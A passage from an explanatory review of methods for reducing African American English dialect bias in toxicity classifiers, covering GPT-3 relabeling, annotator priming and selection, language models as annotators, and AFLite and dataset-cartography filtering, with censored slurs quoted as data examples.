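The fall in the AAE false positive rate could be due to chance, and relabeling's lead over the other corrections is even smaller. The best filtered classifier wrongly flagged 13.71% of non-toxic AAE tweets, four more tweets than the relabeled one, and its F1 was a point higher (92.61%). Zhou concludes that the other methods are "much less effective" than relabeling against dialectal bias. The AAE false positive rate alone doesn't support so strong a claim, although relabeling also narrowed the racial gap on tweets from outside the dataset more than any other method.

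Zhou did not report the relabeled classifier's false positive rates for identity mentions, slurs or swear words. The rate for swear words may well have fallen, because tweets that lost a swear word in the rewrite keep their original wording in the training data, now with a non-toxic label. There is less reason to expect a change for identity mentions.

### Weak points in the procedure

The classifier used to relabel the tweets was trained on the original, possibly wrong labels, so it can correct only errors that it doesn't make itself. A classifier trained on those labels flags most harmless tweets that contain swear words as toxic, so if the rewritten tweet keeps the swear word, a wrong toxic label will usually remain.

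In two more of the published examples, both of which look harmless, the label depended on whether GPT-3 happened to keep the profanity. "Retweet if you f\*ck with this", where the phrase means "if you like this", became "Retweet if you like this!" and received a non-toxic label. "Oh f\*cking hell take a day off man" became "oh f\*ck take a day off man" and stayed toxic. GPT-3's output was also partly random, so a second run could produce different rewrites and labels.

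The second judge's training data included many of these same rewrites, probably with their original toxic labels. That would bias the judge toward labeling them toxic.

Nothing in the wording of the "take a day off" tweet is distinctively AAE, which also raises a question about the selection step. Zhou and colleagues assigned each tweet to whichever of the dialect model's four categories was most probable, so a tweet could be
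 classed as AAE with a probability just over 25%. At Halevy and colleagues' threshold of 60%, the entire dataset has only 1,265 AAE tweets. The dialect model must therefore have given most of Zhou's 8,260 tweets less than a 60% probability of being AAE. The relabeling may have corrected the labels of many tweets that contain ordinary swearing, as well as those of tweets in dialect.

A rewrite can also remove the word at issue. All four example pairs drop either "ass" or "n\*gga", so GPT-3 was likely to do the same. Changing "his ass" to "him" keeps the meaning intact. But if GPT-3 changed "shut your b\*tch ass up" (an invented example) to "please be quiet", the classifier judging the rewrite would label an insult as non-toxic.

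The right label for a tweet containing a slur depends on who wrote it. In another published example, GPT-3 changed "That n\*gga needs anger management" to "That guy needs anger management", and the tweet's label became non-toxic. That label is correct if the writer is African American, but the procedure relies only on the dialect model's AAE score, which is a poor guide to a writer's race.

It is also unclear how much the rewriting contributed. Any classifier misses some toxic tweets, so the judge would have labelled some of the 8,260 originals non-toxic without a rewrite. Zhou's accuracy and F1 figures imply that the uncorrected classifier misses about 6% of toxic-labelled tweets in the test set, although the share is probably lower for AAE tweets, which it flags more readily. Running the judge on the unrewritten tweets would show how much difference the rewriting made. A second control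 would be to change 954 toxic AAE labels at random. Moving any AAE tweets from toxic to non-toxic weakens the correlation between the dialect and the label, so even random relabeling might lower the AAE false positive rate. The fall in that rate therefore adds little to the evidence from the sample of 50 that Zhou's procedure picked the right tweets.

The method does not extend to identity mentions. Zhou notes that a good translation between dialects preserves a sentence's meaning, while replacing a minority group with a majority group changes it. Writing that Muslims should leave the country is a different statement from writing that Christians should, so the two need not share a label.

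Zhou presents this as a proof of concept and strongly cautions against using it in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE in training, and language models sometimes produce toxic text unprompted, which could make some rewrites more toxic than the originals. Limited exposure to AAE is still a concern with later models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites figures putting AAE at 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major pretraining datasets, and attributes the low share to filters that disproportionately remove the dialect. Zhou recommends using pairs written by people and recruiting AAE speakers or experts to do the labeling.

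### Telling annotators about the dialect

Zhou's idea grew out of an experiment with human annotators. Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets, balanced by dialect and toxicity category, and collected five new annotations per tweet under each of three conditions, with different crowdworkers in each. The control group saw only the tweet. The dialect group also saw the tweet's dialect as estimated by an AI system. The race group was told that the tweet's author was likely Black or African American. The workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, answering no, maybe or yes, scored as 0, 0.5 and 1.

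For the AAE tweets, the answers were:

| | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 110 | 143 | 81 |
| Could offend anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend anyone: no | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Could offend anyone: mean score | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Offensive to the worker: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offensive to the worker: mean score | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

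Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly lowered their ratings of whether it offended them personally.

This is good evidence that the labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, but weaker evidence that priming makes labels more accurate. Besides naming the dialect, the instructions told both primed groups that "n\*gga" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when spoken by Black people, and included worked examples marked as not toxic. Some workers may have just followed the hint, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Around three quarters of the workers in every group were white. The results also do not show whether the workers became more lenient towards AAE tweets that really were abusive. Sap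 and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment does not test how the labels would affect one.

The control group, which was not told about dialect, gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.59 with the original labels in the Davidson dataset but only 0.33 with those in the Founta dataset. New annotators will disagree with many of the Founta labels even if no one tells them about dialect. Developers who have a dataset relabeled should include a group like this so that they don't mistake ordinary disagreement for the correction of bias.

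Garg and colleagues add that priming can sometimes feed annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

### Choosing the annotators

If the labels depend on who annotates the data, a developer might choose different annotators. The two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* tested which differences between annotators affect the labels, using American crowdworkers who also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

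In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five of the posts were in AAE, five contained swear words and five expressed anti-Black views, with no overlap between the groups. The second study was closer to ordinary annotation. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAE from the Founta dataset, and these posts could also contain swear words or slurs. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post.

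In the first study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. The links were much weaker for AAE posts. Annotators with higher scores on the same scale rated these posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. No trait was significantly related to how offensive annotators found the AAE posts.

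The second study found somewhat clearer effects for AAE. Conservatives rated the posts as more offensive (a regression coefficient of 0.14, allowing for differences between individual annotators) and more racist (0.21). The effect was largest for AAE posts that contained "n\*gga", which conservatives rated as more racist (0.47).

The researchers expected white annotators to rate AAE as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no such difference in either study. Only about 80 of the 641 participants in the first study were Black, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a modest one, and five posts are a narrow sample of a dialect. Even so, the result suggests that the simplest remedy, recruiting Black annotators, may not be enough. Many African Americans do not speak AAE, and opinions about the dialect vary among those who do.

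Fluency in the dialect may be a better criterion. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied emotion labels for tweets from the Los Angeles area. They scored tweets by the density of AAE features and sampled 875, half of them with a high density. Three African American speakers of AAE and nine non-speakers rated each tweet for seven emotions. For the AAE-heavy tweets, only the three speakers' ratings counted towards the reference label. An emotion was marked present if two annotators saw a slight trace of it or one saw it strongly.

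Ratings by people who did not speak AAE depended significantly more on profanity-related features, such as the "his ass" construction and "n\*gga", than AAE speakers' ratings did. Automatic emotion classifiers had the same weakness. SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few AAE features and in 60% of those with many.

Dorn and colleagues studied anger and disgust, which are related to toxicity but distinct from it. Their three AAE-speaking annotators cannot represent all speakers of AAE, and four of the twelve annotators also co-wrote the paper. The result still fits the pattern in toxicity labels, where outsiders seem to react to the profanity in AAE more than to the message. The AAE speakers generally reported more emotion than the other annotators, except for disgust in AAE-heavy tweets, so they were not simply more lenient. Relabeling by speakers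 may therefore add some toxic labels while removing others, which Zhou's procedure could not do.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) offers a way to test whether the choice of annotators affects the labels in a particular dataset. It uses three pools of raters: those who identify as African American, those who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool of those who identify as neither. Ordinary crowdsourcing mixes these groups, which would obscure any difference between them. A developer could adapt the design to dialect by grouping raters by their fluency in African American English.

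### Language models as annotators

Language models can now follow written labelling instructions without the rewriting step or a specially trained classifier, and many teams use them to annotate data. Studies so far suggest that these models have their own dialect bias.

In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) ran the most direct test of relabeling. They had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the new labels. The classifiers assigned tweets in African American English (AAE) to categories such as hate and abuse more often than tweets in Standard American English, and they had higher false positive rates on AAE. This gap shows that the new labels are biased, but it does not by itself show whether they are more or less biased than the human labels they would replace.

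Okpala and Cheng also tried adding dialect information to the prompt, as Sap and colleagues had done with human annotators. This had the opposite effect on the models, which assigned AAE tweets to the negative categories more often when told about the dialect. An instruction that helps human annotators may therefore not help a language model.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) isolated the effect of dialect by holding the content fixed. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in two versions, one in Standard American English and one with documented features of AAE such as habitual "be", "ain't" and omitted "is" and "are". Nineteen models from nine organisations rated each version up to 50 times. Eighteen of the 19 labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average. All 19 rated them angrier, by 15 points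 on average.

A gap of 9 points over 20 messages amounts to about two messages changing from non-toxic to toxic. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all judged the same 20 pairs, and one or two badly matched pairs could push every model's results in the same direction. But Okpala and Cheng found the same bias with real tweets, so an accident of wording probably doesn't explain it. The newest models Törnberg tested date from 2025, so a developer who plans to use a later one should repeat the test.

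A model can pass a bias test that swaps names or identity words and still mislabel AAE. In Törnberg's other experiment, when biographical sketches differed only in a first name, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names. When dialect was the cue instead, all 19 rated AAE writers as less hireable, by 31 points on average. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports a similar result from earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which language models gave comparatively positive descriptions of African Americans when the text named the race, but negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. The contrast was sharper in models trained on human feedback.

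Training on human feedback may be part of the cause. It relies on reward models, which score a language model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences on AAE texts than on mainstream ones, and that they often gave AAE-aligned texts lower scores.

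Another option is to ask a language model to answer as a member of a particular group, instead of paying an annotator from that group. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima et al., 2025) compared models given such personas with human annotators. The models were also biased, but in significantly different ways from the people, so a model with a persona is a poor substitute for an annotator who speaks the dialect.

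Labels for text about identity groups depend heavily on which model assigns them. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared moderation systems built on language models across 125 groups in *Model-Dependent Moderation* and found systematic differences in their thresholds for classifying content as harmful. If a developer relabels half a dataset with one model and half with another, the labels may follow two different standards, and a classifier trained on them could learn a new spurious correlation between a group and toxicity.

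None of these studies shows a language model relabeling toxicity data with less dialect bias than the original annotators had. They do offer some support for Zhou's use of WAE rewrites, because language models rate the same message more harshly in AAE, and a model given only the rewrite cannot react to the dialect. Labeling the rewrites with a model not trained on the Founta labels would also remove the circularity. Nobody appears to have tested that combination, and it would still depend on rewrites that preserve real insults.

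### What relabeling costs

Human relabeling is labor-intensive because each tweet needs several judgements. Collecting five for each of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets would mean 41,300 judgements. Sap and colleagues told their workers to expect to spend about five minutes on each tweet, using a long form that also covered intent and sexual content. At that pace, the job would take over 3,400 hours. A single yes-or-no question might take 30 seconds, which would reduce the total to about 340 hours. Fluent speakers of AAE are also harder to recruit than general crowdworkers. Dorn and colleagues relied on three of them for about 440 AAE-heavy tweets.

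Language models can easily label large volumes of text. Törnberg collected more than four million judgements between January and March 2026. The main expense is then checking the labels. Developers commonly compare a model's labels with human labels on a small random sample, but Törnberg argues that this is unlikely to expose the bias. The Founta dataset contains so little AAE that a random sample of 500 tweets would include between five and ten AAE tweets. Asking the model to explain its labels does not help much either, since models rarely mention the dialect as a reason. Matched pairs work better. The developer has AAE speakers write a few hundred messages in both dialects and counts how often the label changes with the dialect.

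The defensible approach that takes the least work is probably to select tweets for relabeling automatically and have people decide the labels. In Zhou's experiment, five speakers of AAE could each have reviewed all 954 proposed changes in about 40 hours of combined work, at 30 seconds a judgement. Their review would have caught most of the changes that Zhou's own readers disagreed with. It would have missed wrong labels that the procedure didn't propose changing, so a developer should also send the reviewers a random sample of the other AAE tweets labeled toxic, along with any selected by a second method, such as tweets that are hard for a model to learn.

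## Filtering the training data with AFLite and dataset cartography

To filter a dataset, the developer scores each training post by how easily a model can predict its label, then keeps only the posts in one range of scores.

These filters are attractive mainly because nobody has to name the bias in advance. Zhou's relabeling needed a dialect model, and the usual measurements of lexical bias need a list of words, but a classifier can pick up cues that no one would think to list. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) traced a hate speech classifier's mistakes on the Davidson dataset to individual tokens. Apart from known hate terms, the most influential tokens included the full stop, the @ sign, "you" and "the".

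Zhou tried two filters, AFLite and dataset cartography. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had developed both for other language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

### How AFLite chooses what to discard

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a large dataset of pronoun puzzles of the same name. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues then worked out the theory and tested the algorithm more widely in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). The algorithm is based on the assumption that if even a very simple classifier can reliably predict an example's label, the example probably contains a shortcut.

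The procedure has six steps.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on a small part of the data, then set that part aside for good. For the pronoun puzzles, this took 6,000 of 53,000 examples.
2. Run every remaining example through the model once and store the result, a long list of numbers that represents the text. These representations stay fixed from here on.
3. Split the examples at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the numbers, on one part and let it predict the labels of the other. Do this for many random splits.
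4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
5. Discard the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, but never one whose score is below a chosen threshold.
6. Go back to step 3 with what is left. Stop when the dataset has shrunk to the target size or when too few examples are above the threshold.

For example i, the score is

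p(i) = (correct held-out predictions for i) / (all held-out predictions for i)

If a tweet is held out in 40 splits and the linear classifiers predict its label correctly in 38 of them, its score is 0.95. The average score over a whole dataset is the accuracy to expect from a linear classifier on unseen examples, which Le Bras and colleagues call the dataset's representation bias. The goal is to find the subset of a given minimum size with the lowest representation bias. There are too many subsets to check, so AFLite approximates the search by removing the highest-scoring examples in each round.

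The repetition matters because the linear classifiers in each new round have to find weaker patterns, which changes the scores. Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a version that used one model and removed the most predictable examples in a single pass. RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model from 2019, reached 72.1% accuracy on the data left by the single pass and 62.6% on the data left by the full procedure, so the single pass had left more patterns that the model could use.

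AFLite's best-known success was on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on SNLI tend to label two sentences with many words in common as agreeing in meaning. In 2020, RoBERTa-large was tested on a separate set of pairs for which that label is wrong. It scored 88.4% after training on all 550,000 SNLI pairs, 94.1% after training on the third that AFLite kept, and 56.6% after training on a random third. On questions that needed general knowledge, however, the model trained on the random third did better than the one trained on AFLite's third (56.4% against 53.9%).

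### How dataset cartography sorts examples

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) takes its scores from the training run. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on the full dataset and, after each epoch (one complete pass through the data), records the probability that the classifier gives to each example's label in the dataset. After E epochs, two numbers summarise the record for each example.

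Confidence is the mean of these probabilities:

μ<sub>i</sub> = (1/E) · Σ<sub>e</sub> p<sub>e</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)

Variability is their standard deviation:

σ<sub>i</sub> = √( Σ<sub>e</sub> (p<sub>e</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) − μ<sub>i</sub>)² / E )

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the text, y<sub>i</sub> is its label in the dataset and p<sub>e</sub> is the classifier's probability at the end of epoch e. Plotting each example by these two numbers produces a "data map" with three recognisable regions. The tweets and probabilities below are invented.

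| Tweet | Label in the data | Probability of that label after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shut up you worthless b\*tch" | toxic | 0.90, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | easy |
| "this heat is no f\*cking joke" | non-toxic | 0.15, 0.60, 0.35, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.24 | ambiguous |
| "can't wait for the weekend" | toxic | 0.12, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | hard |

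Confidence is measured against the dataset's label, even if that label is wrong. In the last row, the classifier gives a high probability that the tweet is harmless, and the tweet counts as hard only because someone labelled it toxic. A correctly labelled tweet can also count as hard. For example, "Women like her belong in the kitchen" is abusive but contains no swear word or slur, so a classifier that relies on such words would keep misclassifying it.

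The regions also depend on the model, so a weaker model may put the same example in a different region. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same model gave similar maps, with correlations of at least 0.75 between runs.

The main result in 2020 came from the WinoGrande puzzles. RoBERTa-large trained on the most ambiguous third of them scored 87.6% on an older, independently written set of pronoun puzzles. Training on all of the data gave 86.0%, a random third 85.6%, and the highest-confidence third 83.9%. On WinoGrande's own validation set, training on all of the data did slightly better than training on the ambiguous third (79.7% against 78.7%).

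The model needed a small share of easy examples to learn. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained it on only the most ambiguous 17% of the puzzles, it did no better than guessing. It learned once they replaced a tenth of that subset with easy examples. AFLite removes the easiest examples first, so setting its target size very low may cause the same problem.

### The experiment on toxic tweets

Zhou applied both methods to the Founta training data and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on what remained. The filters first produced four subsets, each half the size of the original data: the tweets that AFLite kept, the most ambiguous tweets, the hardest and the easiest. Zhou then cut each subset to 33% of the original data, matching the share of toxic tweets in the full training set.

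Keeping the toxic share constant matters because a filter can change it by accident. If most of the discarded tweets were toxic, the new classifier would train on a smaller share of toxic tweets and flag fewer tweets overall. Its FPR would fall for every group, even if it treated identity words and dialect the same way as before. On the Davidson dataset, where most tweets are labelled toxic, Zhou could not make this adjustment and the filters failed.

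The other safeguard was a random third of the training data, used to measure how much training on fewer tweets changes a classifier's mistakes. The random subset lowered the FPR for identity mentions from 10.2% to 9.3%, so about a quarter of the hard subset's apparent improvement over the uncorrected classifier would have come from shrinking the data alone. It raised the FPR for swear words from 64.7% to 67.2%, so comparing the hard subset with the uncorrected classifier understates the effect of filtering there. Repeating the experiment with several random subsets would be more reliable, since a single draw can give an unusual result by chance.

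The names of the subsets are a little misleading, because each subset is half of the data. The uncorrected classifier gets 94% of the test tweets right. If it does about as well on the training tweets, most of the "hard" half is tweets that it classifies correctly but with less confidence than the rest. The hard and ambiguous halves probably also overlap a good deal, which would explain why they gave similar results.

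The filters changed the correlations with the toxic label as follows.

| Training data | Identity mentions (NOI) | Slurs (OI) | Swear words (ONI) | African American English (AAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.0445 | 0.2641 | 0.6718 | 0.4079 |
| Random third | 0.0345 | 0.2603 | 0.6683 | 0.4027 |
| AFLite | 0.0434 | 0.2458 | 0.6016 | 0.3577 |
| Ambiguous | 0.0126 | 0.1968 | 0.5839 | 0.2965 |
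| Hard | 0.0081 | 0.1853 | 0.5849 | 0.2878 |
| Easy | 0.0772 | 0.3661 | 0.7720 | 0.5347 |

The hard and ambiguous subsets have weaker correlations in every column and the easy subset has stronger ones, as one would expect if easy tweets are those that fit the shortcut. AFLite weakened the correlations for swear words and AAE but left the correlation for identity mentions unchanged. Linear classifiers predict most toxic tweets in this dataset from their swear words, so a cue as weak as an identity mention would rarely lead AFLite to discard a tweet.

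The classifiers trained on these subsets gave the following results on the test set. Rates for slurs are left out because they are based on only about 14 harmless tweets.

| Training data | FPR, identity mentions | FPR, swear words | FPR, AAE | F1, whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data (uncorrected) | 10.24% | 64.72% | 16.84% | 92.33% |
| Random third | 9.33% | 67.15% | 16.67% | 92.18% |
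| AFLite | 11.26% | 67.97% | 16.84% | 91.94% |
| Ambiguous | 7.39% | 64.39% | 15.99% | 92.45% |
| Hard | 6.26% | 61.95% | 13.71% | 92.61% |
| Easy | 5.92% | 60.33% | 19.46% | 91.94% |

AFLite did no better than the random third on any of these measures. The hard subset did better than the random third on all of them, and its F1 was slightly higher than that of the full data, with a third of the tweets. The differences in FPR are based on few tweets. For identity mentions, the random and hard subsets differ by about nine tweets out of 293. The small gain in F1 is more reliable because it is measured on the whole test set of 12,893 tweets.

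### Fewer false alarms, more missed abuse

Zhou does not report how many toxic tweets with identity mentions each classifier missed, but the number follows from other figures Zhou reports. Of the 602 test tweets with identity mentions, 309 appear to be labelled toxic. Given that count and a classifier's FPR, only one number of missed tweets fits its F1 score for this group.

| Training data | Harmless tweets flagged (of 293) | Toxic tweets missed (of 309) | Total errors |
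|---|---|---|---|
| Full data (uncorrected) | 30 | 33 | 63 |
| Random third | 27 | 37 | 64 |
| AFLite | 33 | 28 | 61 |
| Ambiguous | 22 | 43 | 65 |
| Hard | 18 | 44 | 62 |
| Easy | 17 | 59 | 76 |

Compared with the uncorrected classifier, the one trained on hard tweets wrongly flagged 12 fewer harmless tweets but missed 11 more toxic ones, so its total number of errors hardly changed. The one trained on AFLite-filtered data wrongly flagged three more harmless tweets and missed five fewer toxic ones. On tweets that mention a minority, none of the filters made the classifier noticeably better at telling abuse from harmless talk, and they mostly just changed how often it flagged tweets.

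The same shift shows up across the whole test set. Accuracy and F1 together imply that the classifier trained on hard tweets missed roughly 50 more toxic tweets than the uncorrected one and wrongly flagged nearly 90 fewer harmless ones. It therefore made about 40 fewer errors in total, but it was also less likely to flag tweets in general. Its FPR fell by about a fifth both overall and on AAE tweets, so harmless AAE tweets were still flagged more often than other harmless tweets, by about the same ratio as before.

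Whether this trade is worth making depends on the platform. Missing more abuse aimed at minorities is a serious drawback in a correction that is supposed to help them, although some of the missed tweets may be harmless ones that annotators mislabelled. Raising the cut-off above which a classifier flags a post would also make it flag fewer posts, and is much simpler than filtering. A fair test of filtering would raise the uncorrected classifier's cut-off until it flags as many tweets as the filtered one, and then compare their errors in each group. Zhou did not run this comparison, so most of the hard subset's advantage on identity mentions is hard to credit to filtering.

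The trade-off also partly explains why the classifier trained on easy tweets flagged fewer harmless tweets with identity mentions, despite the stronger identity correlation in its training data. Easy toxic tweets usually contain an obvious swear word or slur. A classifier that sees few other kinds of toxic tweet has little chance to learn to recognize abuse without such words, so it will tend to label a tweet that mentions Muslims or gay people as harmless if it contains no profanity. This reduces false alarms and is also consistent with the classifier's 59 missed tweets, by far the most of any classifier. The identity correlation was still tiny, at 0.077, so the classifier had much better cues to rely on.

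This explanation does not account for the lower FPR on swear words, which should have risen if the classifier relied on them more. Chance may have played a part, because this FPR varied widely across the three training runs on the easy subset, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points against 0.6 for the random subset. Zhou suspects errors in the test labels. On three test tweets that Zhou considers mislabelled, the classifier trained on easy tweets agreed with the annotators every time. One of them was a jibe at a white user, which the annotators had labelled non-toxic and the classifier trained on hard tweets flagged as toxic. Annotators labelled the easy tweets predictably, so a classifier trained on those tweets may get better at predicting annotators' labels, including the mistaken ones.

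### Why cleaner data can still give a biased classifier

Zhou concludes that weaker correlations in the data "might not necessarily lead to debiased models", but data correlations and model bias still appear related. If the easy subset is left out, ranking the subsets by their identity-mention correlation gives the same order as ranking them by the FPR of the classifiers trained on them. For AAE, the two orders are nearly the same, and the easy subset has both the strongest correlation and the highest FPR. The main thing left to explain is why so much bias remained after filtering.

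For swear words, part of the explanation is that the filters did not remove much of the correlation with the toxic label. It fell from 0.67 in the full data to 0.58 in the hard subset, which is still strong. If a quarter of the tweets in that subset contain a swear word, as in the test set, then about 86% of the tweets with a swear word are labelled toxic, compared with 93% in the full data. Flagging every tweet with a swear word therefore still works very well on that subset, and a classifier will learn to do it.

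Even a much more thorough clean-up may not be enough. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, worked with sentence-pair tasks, in which some single words give away the answer although none should. In SNLI, for example, 2,368 of the 2,381 training examples that contain "nobody" are labelled as contradictions. Serrano and colleagues gave every training example a weight and adjusted the weights until thousands of words were spread more evenly across the labels. Filtering is a cruder version of this method, in which every weight is either one or zero.

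They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the reweighted data and compared its accuracy on test examples in which a telltale word came with its usual label and on those in which it came with an unusual one. A model that did not rely on these words would be equally accurate on both. On two of the three datasets, the models still did better on the usual pairings, with very strong evidence for the difference (p-values of 0.000012 or less). The p-values were larger than before the reweighting, which suggests that the bias had weakened, although a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. On the third dataset, the fine-tuned models had shown little bias even before the reweighting. Small networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased on all three datasets, so RoBERTa's pretraining cannot fully explain the bias.

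Serrano and colleagues offer several possible reasons, and each has a counterpart in toxicity data.

One problem is a lack of variety. Giving more weight to the few examples with an unusual label does not create new ones, and a model trained repeatedly on the same few may not learn what they have in common. In Zhou's test set, only about 6% of the tweets with swear words are labelled non-toxic. If the training data is similar, roughly 1,100 of its 70,000 or so tweets contain swear words but are labelled non-toxic. Filtering can raise the share of these tweets in the data, but it cannot add more of them and may remove some.

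An example may have an unusual label because something went wrong when the data was collected. A tweet that contains a slur but is labeled non-toxic could be a friendly greeting between speakers of African American English, or an insult that the annotators misjudged.

The third reason is that balancing single words can unbalance combinations of words. Serrano and colleagues sampled 200 two-word sequences from each dataset and measured how far their label distributions were from the overall one. After the reweighting, the average gap grew in all three datasets, and in SNLI it doubled, from 0.059 to 0.122. A model can recover the old word bias through these pairs. In tweets, a filter might weaken the link between "ass" and the toxic label but leave "yo ass" and "his ass", which are phrases that mark AAE, as strongly tied to it as before.

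In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz, who had co-written the cartography paper two years earlier, and Stanovsky (2022) argue that this problem has no clean solution. They start with a toy dataset of four film reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could learn from this how "not" changes an adjective's meaning. It could just as well memorise the four pairs, and then it would label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

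To remove the remaining shortcuts, one could balance pairs of words as well, then triples, and so on, but once every combination up to the length of the longest text is equally common under both labels, a model has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate level of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and keep the useful signal, though they accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help a model generalise.

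They also question whether removing every correlation is desirable, since people rely on default meanings when context is missing. This objection is stronger for toxicity than for sentence pairs, because a swear word is some evidence that a tweet is rude, while "nobody" is no evidence that two sentences contradict each other. A filter that removes easy examples cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate cue. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may discard examples that are simply easy. When they made it filter SNLI more strictly, human accuracy on the remaining pairs also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

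Garg and colleagues attribute the weaker-than-hoped results of debiasing methods borrowed from other language tasks to how subjective toxicity is. AFLite and cartography both treat the dataset's label as correct and measure only how easy it is to predict. That is reasonable for sentence pairs, but for tweets in AAE the correctness of the label is in dispute.

One alternative is to keep all the posts and hide individual words. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) ranked word fragments by how strongly they predicted hate speech on Twitter, Reddit, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Two annotators sorted the top 200 into those that can themselves be hateful and those that should not affect the classification, such as "muslim", "women" and "people". Masking the latter reduced false alarms on posts with identity terms on all four platforms. But when the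 fairness gains came from masking identity terms, the classifiers got worse at detecting hate speech on platforms they had not been trained on. Masking also requires someone to judge each word, which filtering was meant to avoid.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

The hard region of a data map contains many labelling errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues showed this by flipping the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande examples, chosen from the easy region, and retraining. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence. They also trained a simple detector to recognise mislabelled examples from confidence alone. It flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 SNLI examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels, and judged 76% of the flagged examples in it to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

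Training on hard tweets would therefore concentrate the errors, which could be a serious problem depending on how much data the filter keeps. If 6% of the labels in a dataset are careless mistakes, all of them in the hard half, a developer who keeps that half ends up with 12% wrong labels, which a large pretrained model can usually tolerate. A developer who keeps only the hardest tenth could end up with 60%. Zhou kept the hardest half before downsampling, and the classifier's F1 did not fall.

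An experiment with images suggests the same. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) ranked training images by difficulty and tested whether dropping the hardest, which are often mislabelled, improves the network. It helped when the researchers discarded 60% of the data but not when they discarded 50%, because enough other examples then remained that the noisy ones did no harm.

The labelling errors that cause dialectal bias, however, end up in a different part of the data map from careless mistakes. Suppose 100 harmless tweets contain "his ass", and annotators wrongly labelled 90 of them as toxic. A classifier trained on these tweets will learn that "his ass" means toxic, so it will predict the 90 wrong labels with high confidence and keep misclassifying the other 10 tweets. The 90 mislabelled tweets will therefore appear on the map as easy to learn, and the 10 correctly labelled ones as hard.

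A test by Le Bras and colleagues on synthetic data probably shows the same effect. They added a misleading cue to most of the data points and flipped the labels of some of those points. AFLite, which removes the points that are easiest to predict, removed most of the flipped ones, presumably because the cue agreed with the flipped labels and made them predictable.

Training on hard tweets is therefore likely to help somewhat, because they include the cases in which annotators labeled a tweet non-toxic despite a swear word or a feature of dialect. But data maps are commonly used to find hard examples and delete them as noise, which could make dialectal bias worse. In the example, this would delete the ten correct labels and keep the ninety wrong ones. The easy subset in Zhou's experiment is close to what such a deletion would leave, and the classifier trained on it had the highest FPR on AAE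 tweets.

The same reasoning applies to choosing tweets for people to relabel. Reviewing the hard region will reveal isolated labelling errors, along with some correct labels that look like errors. Reviewers should also look at AAE tweets that are labelled toxic and are easy for the classifier, to find labels that reflect a shared misreading of the dialect.

Many hard tweets have no clearly wrong label because reasonable people disagree about them. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) drew data maps for three datasets of offensive or hateful posts and compared each post's confidence with the share of annotators who had voted for the majority label. The correlations were 0.44, 0.37 and 0.45, so disagreement accounts for 14% to 20% of the variation in confidence. That is enough to show that low confidence doesn't prove a label is wrong. *Ground-Truth,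 Whose Truth?* (2021) likewise warns that disagreement over toxic text may reflect the diversity of the annotators rather than poor labels.
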